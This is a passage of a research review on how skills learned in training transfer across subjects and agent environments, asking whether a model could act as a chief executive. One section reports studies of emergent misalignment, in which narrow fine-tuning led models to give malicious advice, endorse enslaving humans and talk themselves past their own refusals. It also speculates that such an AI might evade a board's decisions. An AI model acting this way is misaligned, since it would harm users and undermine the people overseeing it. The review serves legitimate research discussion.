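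"Diversity" can mean either more tasks of one kind or more kinds of task, as *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. A thousand pricing exercises are diverse in the first sense, and a mixture of pricing, hiring and negotiation is diverse in the second. The same paper notes that researchers still lack a clear theoretical justification for when and how diversity helps train transformers, the type of network behind large language models. There is experimental evidence that it helps. For example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *DIVE* that more varied tool-use tasks improved performance on unfamiliar ones more than extra data did.

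A chief executive's job fits the theory badly in two further ways. First, the second part of the formula shrinks only as *m*, the number of fresh examples, grows, and a new chief executive may see the results of very few large decisions in her first year. Second, an input covering three years of a company's history would be very long, and *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023), which analyses in-context learning, warns that transfer may fail when a model's input is longer than any in its training.

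### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Even perfect transfer of human skill might only produce a model as good as the people it learned from. If 60% of players would make one move in a chess position and 40% another, a perfect imitator makes the first move 60% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that such an imitator can never beat its best teacher if all the teachers contribute equally to the examples of every situation, because its score is the average of theirs.

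Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how often it picks something other than its most likely answer, can get around this. At a temperature near zero, the model picks its most likely answer almost every time, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts who produced its training data. This vote can make the model score higher than the best of those experts, which Zhang and colleagues call "transcendence".

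Suppose eleven advisers each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least six of them are, which happens about 75% of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if all eleven read the same newsletter and repeat its opinion, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as each adviser alone.

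Real advisers would be somewhere in between, and a little shared error makes the majority much less accurate. Suppose a common belief misleads every adviser on three questions in ten, while on the other seven each adviser is independently right about 86% of the time. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority can't be right more than 70% of the time, however many advisers there are.

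Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained small models to predict the next character in written records of games, without access to the rules or the board. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anybody in their data. The 1500 model did no better than the players it learned from.

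Much of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player is more than random mistakes. They did find less variety in the moves of stronger players, though they could measure it only in common positions. They also say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

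### Choosing between experts and combining them

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from: averaging out their errors, picking the right expert for each question, and combining facts that are spread across different experts. They built a large network of facts about people and places, all fictional so that a model could not have seen them in pretraining. They then invented experts who each knew part of the network, and trained models on what those experts wrote.

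In the test of averaging, each expert had correct beliefs about a random share of the facts and random wrong beliefs about the rest. Even when each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Each question had many possible wrong answers, so the experts' mistakes were scattered and the right answer was still the most common. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among experts who are usually wrong would do very badly.

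Next they gave the experts specialities. Each expert was right about only 1% or 10% of the facts, but wrote mostly about subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. This can work even when people outside a subject share a misconception, because the people who know the subject write more about it. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more often about things they did not understand.

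Combining knowledge was harder. A question might ask for the currency of a person's country when one expert knows which country the person comes from and another knows that country's currency. After training on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts did know, the model correctly answered 34% of the questions that no expert could, compared with 20% for a simple guessing method. Rewording the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it scored more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that writing the step down turns the problem back into one of picking the right expert, first for the country and then for the currency.

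### What this means for executive decisions

The chess result gives some reason to expect a model to avoid individual lapses better than an executive does. One executive might overpay for a company because she dislikes a rival bidder, and another might forget to check when a loan falls due. Most of their colleagues would not make the same mistakes, so a model that chooses the most common answer should largely avoid them. If a few blunders cause most of the losses in business, as they seem to among weak chess players, avoiding them could help a lot.

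Executives probably share other errors, because they read the same books, hire from the same consultancies and watch what their competitors do. If most of an industry decides at the same time to buy its suppliers, the most common answer is to buy one, and lowering the temperature makes the model give that answer more often, even if it is wrong. Decisions such as whether to merge also have few possible answers, so wrong opinions can't spread across many different answers as they did in the network of invented facts.

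Hidden failures are another source of shared error. Suppose 100 companies borrow heavily to expand, 90 of them fail, and the founders of the other ten write memoirs. In the memoirs, borrowing worked every time, and collecting more of them would only strengthen the mistake. The actual record is less lopsided because newspapers report large bankruptcies, but it still lacks the cautious plans that would have worked if somebody had tried them.

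Asking several models would not restore the independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models and models from the same developer share more of them. A board that consulted eleven leading models would get far fewer than eleven independent opinions.

Picking the right expert for each subject looks more promising. Tax lawyers write more about tax than other people do, and engineers write more about engineering, so a model could plausibly give better advice than any one person across all the subjects a chief executive deals with. But the people who know most about being a chief executive seem less likely to be the ones who write most about it. A famous founder may write confidently about industries she has never worked in, while an excellent executive at a little-known company publishes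 nothing. A human chief executive can also ask her finance director and lawyer, so the fair comparison is between the model and the executive with her staff.

Combining knowledge comes closest to the original business that Byrnes asked for. If a chemist knows that a material survives extreme cold and a shipping manager knows which cargoes spoil, a model trained on both facts might come up with a product that neither person has thought of. But somebody must already know each fact. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover *skill discovery*, which an executive in a market with no precedent may need.

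### What the theorems assume

The domain-adaptation bound assumes that cases are drawn independently from a fixed source distribution and a fixed target distribution, but a chief executive's decisions change what she faces next. A model that is right about 95% of separate decisions has about a 36% chance of making twenty in a row without a mistake, if its mistakes are independent. The bound limits the error rate on separate decisions, but it doesn't cover whether a company can recover from a mistake.

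Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the tasks share a representation, that the learner can express it and finds the best fit to the data, and that every task draws its inputs from the same distribution. The last assumption doesn't hold between programming exercises and board meetings, because their inputs differ. The results on imitation also don't cover reinforcement learning, which can also take a model beyond its teachers when there is a way to check its attempts.

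None of these theorems shows that transfer to a chief executive's job must fail, but a guarantee that it will succeed would have to assume some similarity between running a company and the training tasks. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions of this kind a learner needs. Testing such an assumption for companies would take many records of decisions and their results, and the job doesn't produce enough of them.

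The idealised theory of voting assumes that the learner has unlimited data and that every expert covers every possible situation. But in the Lichess data, most chess positions after about move 15 occurred only once, so there were no other players' votes to combine. The models still outplayed their teachers, presumably because they treated similar positions as if they were the same. Two companies are hardly ever in the same position, so a model running one would depend even more on judging correctly which past cases resemble the present one. The theorems leave out this kind of judgement, so they do not predict how well a large model can make it.

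## Experiments that train models on one subject and test them on others

Researchers can measure how well a large language model carries a skill from one subject to another, which the theorems don't predict. They train a model further on one subject, such as mathematics, and compare its scores on other subjects before and after. The results depend a good deal on which model they start with and which tests they choose.

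### What practice at one subject does to the others

Hu and colleagues carried out two studies. In the first, they tested models that other groups had already trained by reinforcement learning. They started with 466 candidates on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, kept a small group with public training data, and added larger and smaller versions, for a total of 18. They gave the same 16 tests to each model and to the model it had been before reinforcement learning. Four tests covered mathematics, seven covered programming, and five covered "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

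On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.19 in the others. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their own subjects, but eight also got worse within them, so some of the training had not worked well.

The most extreme result came from Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, a programming model with seven billion weights. It gained 30.12 points in programming and lost an average of 23.31 elsewhere. Most of the loss came from a single test of legal reasoning, where its score fell from 62% to 18%. It improved on six of the nine tests outside programming, and on one set of school mathematics problems it went from 11% to 80%. The average counts every problem equally, so a test with many problems can outweigh several small ones. If each of the nine tests counted equally, the model would have gained about 14 points outside programming.

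The 30-point gain also needs caution, because some of what the model learned in training may have been how to answer a question. The starting model scored 0.5% on a set of basic programming exercises, probably because it didn't write its answers in a form the scoring program could read.

In their controlled study, Hu and colleagues made three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights and trained each on 40,000 problems from a different subject. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere. Most of its programming scores rose slightly, but its score on a finance test fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. The copy trained on programming also got worse outside its subject.

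The copy that practised knowledge problems got worse at the knowledge tests, and its finance score fell to 41.4%. It was still learning something, since its average reward in training rose by 71%, and it also improved at mathematics.

Hu and colleagues explain this by the structure of the reasoning. They call mathematics and programming structured because their solutions follow definite logical steps in a precise notation. Legal and financial questions are unstructured, since answering them may require reading a long document, recalling background facts and weighing conflicting evidence. In their results, training on structured subjects helped with other structured subjects but not with unstructured ones, while training on unstructured subjects helped somewhat with mathematics.

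To check the explanation, the researchers had one language model solve 1,470 of the test problems and another label each step of its reasoning as, for example, planning, setting up or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in different subjects, using a measure that is zero when two mixes are identical. The measure was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge problems, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge problems. It is a rough practical version of the distance between subjects in the theorems.

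The measure fits the finding that mathematics helps with programming. It explains less well why practice at knowledge problems failed to help with other knowledge problems, since the average distance among those tests was only 0.19, compared with 0.15 among the mathematics tests. A simpler explanation is that knowledge questions depend heavily on facts, and telling a small model whether its answer about a drug was right won't teach it contract law. That would explain why the model gained nothing, but not why it got worse.

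Most of the changes outside the practised subject are small compared with the variation between runs. On a well-known set of 500 mathematics problems, the main mathematics copy scored 87.1%, up from 84.2%. In another run, which Hu and colleagues extended to two passes through the data, the model scored 72.6% on the same problems after the first pass. They also repeated the mathematics training on a different model with three billion weights, which gained 1.41 points in the other subjects. The direction of transfer varied, but all three versions of the experiment that they compare improved the practised subject by about five points more than the others.

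### Practising answers and imitating them

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) also began by testing existing models, more than 20 of them. Most models that had become good at mathematics did not improve much in other subjects, but those trained by reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Because the models also differed in size, data and design, Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison.

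The experiment started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Two copies were then trained on about 47,000 mathematics problems and no other subject. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its final answer was correct. The other learned to imitate correct solutions, including the long working, written by a larger model.

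| Test (percentage correct) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
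| Detecting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning taught the models almost the same amount of mathematics, but imitation made them much worse at other tasks. Huan and colleagues argue that imitation changes a model's behaviour across the board, while reinforcement learning changes only what the task requires. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so it never has to write in a way that was unlikely for it before, whereas imitation makes it copy another model's habits word by word, whether or not they matter to getting the answer right.

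In one of their examples, they asked for a resignation e-mail and counted the tokens in each reply that the original model would have ranked differently. The reinforcement learning copy's reply had 14. The imitation copy's reply had 158, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", because that copy had learned to work through even a resignation e-mail as if it were a competition problem.

Their measurements inside the network support this account less well. They calculated how far the model's internal activity had moved from the original on tests that need little reasoning. It moved almost as far after reinforcement learning (36.9 units) as after imitation (38.2 units), but the average scores on those tests were 53.2% and 21.1%. A third copy, which imitated solutions without the long working, moved 113.7 units and scored 29.0%, so the size of the internal change is a poor guide to the damage.

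A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, attributes the transfer to *on-policy* training, and no longer to reinforcement learning itself. In on-policy training, a model learns from text it has written itself. Supervised training on such text also transferred well.

### Whether imitation really erases abilities

The score of 2.3% at detecting invented facts is suspiciously low, because the test asks for a yes or no and guessing would be right about half the time. The imitation copy could probably still identify many false statements but did not answer in the form the scoring required. "Erased" may therefore be too strong a word.

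Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained the same 14-billion-weight model to imitate solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot in mathematics and gained or lost a little elsewhere, as Huan and colleagues had found. But after eight passes, its scores had risen from 37.5% before this training to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions.

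Scores on many tests fell early in training and then recovered. The model's answers at first became very long and full of unproductive attempts, then grew shorter and more accurate. Training on mathematics solutions is unlikely to have retaught the model to follow instructions, so it probably had that ability throughout, and a half-learned style of writing temporarily hid it.

Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, using the same model, problems and number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests. They do not claim that imitation is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computing and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. But the result suggests that it was too simple to say that only reinforcement learning transfers.

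The quality of the examples also matters. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on human solutions to the same problems, which varied in quality and skipped steps, its programming score fell to 20.4%. That result is discouraging for a company that wants to train an AI executive on old board minutes, which also leave out most of the reasoning.

Their most useful experiment on transfer used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The game contains almost no mathematical knowledge, but the worked examples show a player trying a combination, noticing that it fails, going back and checking the result. After imitating 20,000 games, the 14-billion-weight model improved from 77.8% to 91.5% on the set of 500 mathematics problems and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science. It can't have learned any science from Countdown, so it presumably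 learned to search and check, and applied this to science it had learned earlier.

### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains from reinforcement learning often vanish in unfamiliar subjects, while Huan and colleagues conclude that the gains transfer well. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models they started with. The small model that Hu and colleagues used in their main controlled runs had already learned to reason at length by imitating a much stronger one, so further training could improve its reasoning less and damage it more. The model that Huan and colleagues used had only been through pretraining, so almost any sensible training might have helped it to answer questions properly.

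The model's score on the planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after it practised only mathematics, probably in large part because it learned to give usable answers. Its average score on the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics rose by about 21 points after reinforcement learning, from 30% to 51% (the paper prints 60%, which does not match its four scores). Without the planning test, the average gain would be less than 10 points.

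The two studies also used different tests. Both found that training on mathematics helps with programming. Hu and colleagues found losses mainly in finance and medicine, while Huan and colleagues tested professional knowledge only with the healthcare exams, where scores rose by 2.6 points. So the studies mostly agree that mathematics training helps when a model lacks the reasoning a task requires, and does little when it lacks the knowledge.

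Model size probably matters too. Ren and colleagues trained four models of one family on the same examples. The 14-billion-weight model improved in almost every subject, the eight- and four-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. It copied the length of the solutions but not the reasoning that made them work. Hu and colleagues report that larger models transferred no better, but they compared only a few existing families, and in one of them the larger version was built on a different base model. Ren and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because it was controlled, and it suggests that results from a model with 1.5 billion weights are weak evidence about the models a company would consider.

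### Adding subjects, including ones without right answers

If training on one subject only partly improves performance on others, developers can add more subjects. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a general shift in research from reinforcement learning on a single checkable subject to training on many, and a new problem that improving one ability can interfere with another. Hu and colleagues tried a simple mixture of about 13,000 problems from each of their three subjects. The model gained 1.91 points in programming but lost 2.17 in knowledge and 3.62 in mathematics. This is weak evidence against training on many subjects, because they did not try to choose a good mixture and the mathematics loss came mainly from the set of 500 problems on which their other runs had varied so much.

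*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative comparison, separating the subject a model practises from the kind of reward it receives. The researchers took a pretrained model with four billion weights and trained copies of it on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 questions from many academic subjects, or 5,000 open-ended requests of the kind people make to a chatbot. A program or a small model checked the answers that could be right or wrong. For the open-ended requests, a *reward model* trained on human preferences scored the whole reply.

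Training on mathematics raised a model's score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9% but did not improve its score on graduate-level science. It also improved the model's replies to open-ended requests. On one test, another language model compared these replies with those of an early version of GPT-4, and the share of wins rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. Training on open-ended requests raised it to 79.4%. On a second such test, training on mathematics produced less than half the gain that training on open-ended requests did. Training on checkable questions in many subjects was only slightly better than training on mathematics, and an earlier model trained on 46 times as many of those questions did no better.

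Transfer in the other direction, from open-ended requests to mathematics, was nearly complete. The copy trained on open-ended requests, without being shown any correct answers, scored 79.2% on the set of 500 mathematics problems, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics. It scored slightly lower than the mathematics copy on the hardest competition problems.

Amodei hopes that broad reinforcement learning will produce generality, but these results suggest that adding subjects is not enough if every question has a short answer to check. A model can get better at such questions without getting much better at including what a useful reply needs. Most of what a chief executive writes is more like a reply to an open-ended request. But the tests of open-ended work measure whether another language model rates a reply as better, so they have the problem with model judges described earlier.

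### New skills or old ones

Surprisingly, rewarding a model for pleasant replies to chatbot requests also improved its mathematics. The training may have only drawn out mathematics that the model had learned in pretraining. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 requests were enough for most of the gain in mathematics and programming. That fits this explanation, because 1,000 chatbot requests are too few to teach a model much new mathematics.

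To test whether training gives a model new abilities, researchers have let models try each problem many times. If the original model already solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, training it to succeed every time makes it more reliable but doesn't give it a new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that, with enough attempts, the original models solved more problems than the trained versions. The models trained by Yin and colleagues stayed ahead of the originals on competition problems, but they had at most 32 attempts at each.

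For a company, the distinction matters less than it might seem. An executive who has one good idea in a hundred and can't tell which it is would go from useless to excellent by learning to reliably act on the good one. But if training only draws out skills a model already has, it can't supply one that the model didn't get from pretraining.

The most plausible new skill for a model to learn is a combination of skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model that already performs two operations separately to apply one to the result of the other. Other experiments show that whether a model learns to combine skills depends on what it practises. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both.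 On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Models learn to combine skills much better when they practise combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of joined problems, where the second needed the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A model with four billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, and one with 30 billion scored 78%, compared with 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build solutions with an unfamiliar structure, though some lopsided structures stayed difficult.

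Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills by reinforcement learning alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models practised chains of three to five arithmetic problems. They improved greatly if they had first imitated some two-part examples, but not at all if they had imitated only single problems, even though they had the separate skills. One plausible reason for the lack of improvement is that a model that never gets a chain right never earns a reward. The paper acknowledges that its finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

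*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that developers should prefer checkable tasks with several steps to isolated drills, because practice at combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice at the separate skills may not improve combined tasks. For an AI chief executive, this means that being good at forecasting, contracts and pricing separately is poor evidence that a model can use all three to decide whether to close a factory. Training on exercises that combine them might help considerably. In most of these experiments, though, the researcher decided how the parts fitted together, whereas an executive has to work that out herself, for example by noticing that a pricing problem is really a contract problem.

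The models in these experiments have at most about 30 billion weights, and Yin and colleagues trained each of their main copies for about three hours on eight chips. The leading developers train much larger models for much longer, and the results on model size suggest that those models should transfer better. But the tests consist of separate questions that a model answers in one go, so they don't show how it would handle the consequences of its earlier decisions.

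### When narrow training changes conduct

Training a model on a very narrow task can change its answers on many unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. On unrelated subjects, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the examples instead showed a user requesting flawed code for a computer security class. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same kind of change by training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, including a model with only half a billion weights.

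Training GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code changed how it talks about humanity, but this doesn't mean that a few thousand business exercises could make it a good executive. GPT-4o could already write like a villain because its pretraining data included many examples. The additional training changed which of its existing behaviors it used, and that change could affect every subject at once. An executive also needs knowledge, such as how a pension scheme works, which a change of attitude can't provide.

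Countdown falls between the two. Searching and checking are habits, so they can spread as widely as malice, but they only help where a model has knowledge to apply them to. That would explain why training on the game raised the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's score on the set of 500 mathematics problems by about 14 points, but raised the score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that started out weaker at reasoning, by less than one. It also suggests that narrow training might make an AI executive more persistent and careful in subjects it already understands.

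Ren and colleagues found that the same mathematics training also made their models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The original models often refused briefly. The trained ones reasoned about the request first and found a justification for complying, such as that the answer was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of replies, compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% when the training examples left out the long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist until they found a way past any obstacle, and treated their own refusal as another obstacle. A chief executive with that habit might look for ways around the terms of a bank loan or a board's decision to reject a merger.

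## Experiments that put trained agents into new environments

An agent that has learned to act, observe the result and act again in one environment may not be able to do so in another. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents in one small simulated world at a time, then tested them in others.

The five environments consist entirely of text. In WebShop the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it combines materials into objects, following recipes from the game Minecraft. In ALFWorld it does chores in a simulated house, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid to find and carry things. The agents were two versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, with three billion and seven billion weights.

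### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how well the larger model did before training. After it practised only easy shopping tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. Practising the hard tasks instead would have raised it only slightly more, to 81.4. The model had apparently lacked mostly knowledge of how the shop worked, which it could learn from any task there. Agents also learned to finish tasks in fewer turns. The smaller model averaged 10.8 turns per BabyAI task before training and 4.2 after practising easy ones.

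Scores on hard search questions improved much less, presumably because knowing how a search engine works doesn't help much in deciding what to look for. The larger model's score rose from 10.4 to 21.1 after practice on easy tasks and to 27.0 after practice on hard ones. Xi and colleagues recommend practising easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards. That order gave the best overall score in five of their ten combinations of model and world, so it seems no more than a reasonable default.

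### Unfamiliar environments

The gains were smaller when the world itself changed. This table shows the larger model's average score in each world after it was trained in one of them.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
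| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the world where it was trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained an average of 51 and 3.3 points.

Training on search questions (SearchQA) produced the largest gain on a different task, raising the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1. Before training, the model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box and then get lost in the long list of results. It learned from SearchQA to search for the important details and pick out what it needed. Training on shopping helped much less with search questions, so transfer between two tasks can be much stronger in one direction than in the other.

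In the worst result, the shopping score fell to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the list of permitted actions that BabyAI prints at every turn. The agent came to depend on that list, and when none appeared, it often produced commands that were invalid in the new environment.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training had the opposite effect on the smaller model. Its shopping score nearly doubled, from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Xi and colleagues average eight attempts at each task, which reduces the effect of luck in testing but doesn't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the training. So the small average gain is more trustworthy than any single score in the table.

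### Why a shared skill may not carry over

BabyAI and ALFWorld require much the same skill of finding an object, going to it and picking it up. Yet training in ALFWorld raised the larger model's BabyAI score by only 6 points, while training on shopping raised it by 12. Training in BabyAI raised the ALFWorld score by less than 2 points.

An agent practises fetching only by turning one kind of description into one kind of command. In BabyAI, it turns, steps forward and picks things up by choosing commands from the printed list. ALFWorld has its own commands for taking and placing objects, and it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command. The agent therefore can't tell from the reply whether it used the wrong verb or tried something impossible.

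Copying an action from the list always works in BabyAI, so reinforcement learning gives the agent no extra reward for working out for itself which actions are allowed. In terms of the theorem on transfer, there may be a rule that works well in both environments, but the agent has learned a different one that matches it only in BabyAI.

Agents also lost track of what they had done. Xi and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by cause. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten results caused 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained in other environments.

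Some of these problems would be easy to fix. A company that employed an AI executive could and should build a harness that lists the available tools and explains each error. Executives also act mostly by writing and talking, which language models already do. But nobody can give the AI a list of permitted replies to a finance director who is threatening to resign, and if she answers vaguely, the AI learns about as little as it would from the message "Nothing happens."

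### Practising in several environments

Training in a second environment might correct habits learned in the first that fail elsewhere. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then another, for every ordered pair. It usually kept most of what it had learned first. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, it scored 86.3 in WebShop, almost the same as before, and 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than after training there alone. Some pairs led to larger losses, such as a 9-point drop in TextCraft after the model was next trained on search questions.

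The results in the three worlds that the agent had still not practised are more relevant to an unseen role, and they are disappointing. Averaged over all 20 pairs, scores there were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 after training in a single world. Results varied widely between pairs. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised scores by 15 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 5. Order also mattered, as agents that practised BabyAI before SearchQA scored 16 points higher in TextCraft than agents that practised SearchQA first. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from a forgiving world to a strict one works better.

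The researchers also trained agents in all five worlds, either one after another or mixed together, and the two methods worked about equally well. This left no unfamiliar world to test the agents in, so the result shows that one model can learn all five worlds, but not that this training would help it in a new one.

### What training in one environment costs elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training usually made agents worse in other environments. They used a Llama model with eight billion weights and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The model could do almost nothing in SciWorld, so they first had it imitate examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies by reinforcement learning in each environment,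 and repeated this training so that there were three runs in each.

Each copy's score fell in every world where it had not done this further training. Across these twelve scores, the average loss was 4.4 points. It was 2.2 points after training in SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld.

The contrast with Xi and colleagues' small gains may come partly from the models' starting points. A model that has just learned to imitate examples from three worlds can forget what it learned. In another version of the experiment, the model began with a little practice in WebShop and none in Sokoban. Further training elsewhere cut its WebShop score by more than half but left its Sokoban score roughly unchanged. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model's ALFWorld score also fell, and it had not practised there.

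Liu, Guan and colleagues then found two properties of the training worlds that were associated with smaller losses. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, which they measured in characters. SciWorld, Sokoban and WebShop each show the agent about 3,000 characters, and ALFWorld about 1,600. The other is how much planning a task takes, which they estimated from the number of steps in an attempt. Attempts averaged 34 steps in WebShop and between 42 and 44 in the other worlds. The two training worlds with the smallest losses were high or fairly high on both measures.

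Realism did not seem to matter. Agents trained on a box puzzle scored 13.0% in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, while agents trained in ALFWorld, a simulated house, scored 10.0%, even though SciWorld resembles ALFWorld much more than it resembles the puzzle. Practice in an elaborate imitation of an office may therefore not carry over to a real one.

Liu, Guan and colleagues acknowledge that four worlds are far too few to establish which properties matter. Their measure of planning is also rough. They counted every failed attempt as 50 steps, so a task could appear to require a lot of planning only because the starting model was bad at it.

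To get better evidence, the researchers changed one of the properties directly. In about half of the agent's practice attempts, they added irrelevant details to what it saw, such as the colour of a wall, and left the task the same. Over fifteen comparisons, this raised scores in other environments by an average of 2.8 points. In the clearest case, an agent trained in WebShop scored 25.8% in ALFWorld when trained with the distractions and 17.0% when trained without them. Ignoring irrelevant details is useful in almost any environment, but an agent doesn't need to learn to do it if its training environment has few of them.

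The distractions mostly just reduced the damage from training. The agent ended up better than it had been before training in only one of the fifteen comparisons. One of the suggested distractions is a monitor in the ALFWorld house showing a page from WebShop. If agents saw such pages in training, WebShop was not entirely unfamiliar when they were tested there.

Whether the model had gone through the imitation stage made a larger difference. That stage protected the skills it covered but made others easier to lose. With it, training on Sokoban reduced the shopping score only from 38.3% to 34.0%, while without it the score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The imitation examples did not include Sokoban, and models that had gone through the stage lost more of their Sokoban ability than models that had not.

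Writing out their reasoning also helped agents in a new environment. Agents trained in ALFWorld scored 30.5% in WebShop when they could reason before each action, and 1.0% when they had to act at once. In one version of the experiment, the agents that acted at once did slightly better in ALFWorld, at 77% against 73%. A board that tested agents only on familiar work could therefore choose one that does much worse on unfamiliar work.

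### Whether games improve reasoning

Games can supply unlimited practice because the rules decide who has won. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves, so their opponents improved as they did. The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, all unrelated to the games.

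The average score of a pretrained model with four billion weights rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Playing against an opponent that moved at random didn't help, and models that played a fixed opponent learned to exploit its weaknesses and then stopped improving.

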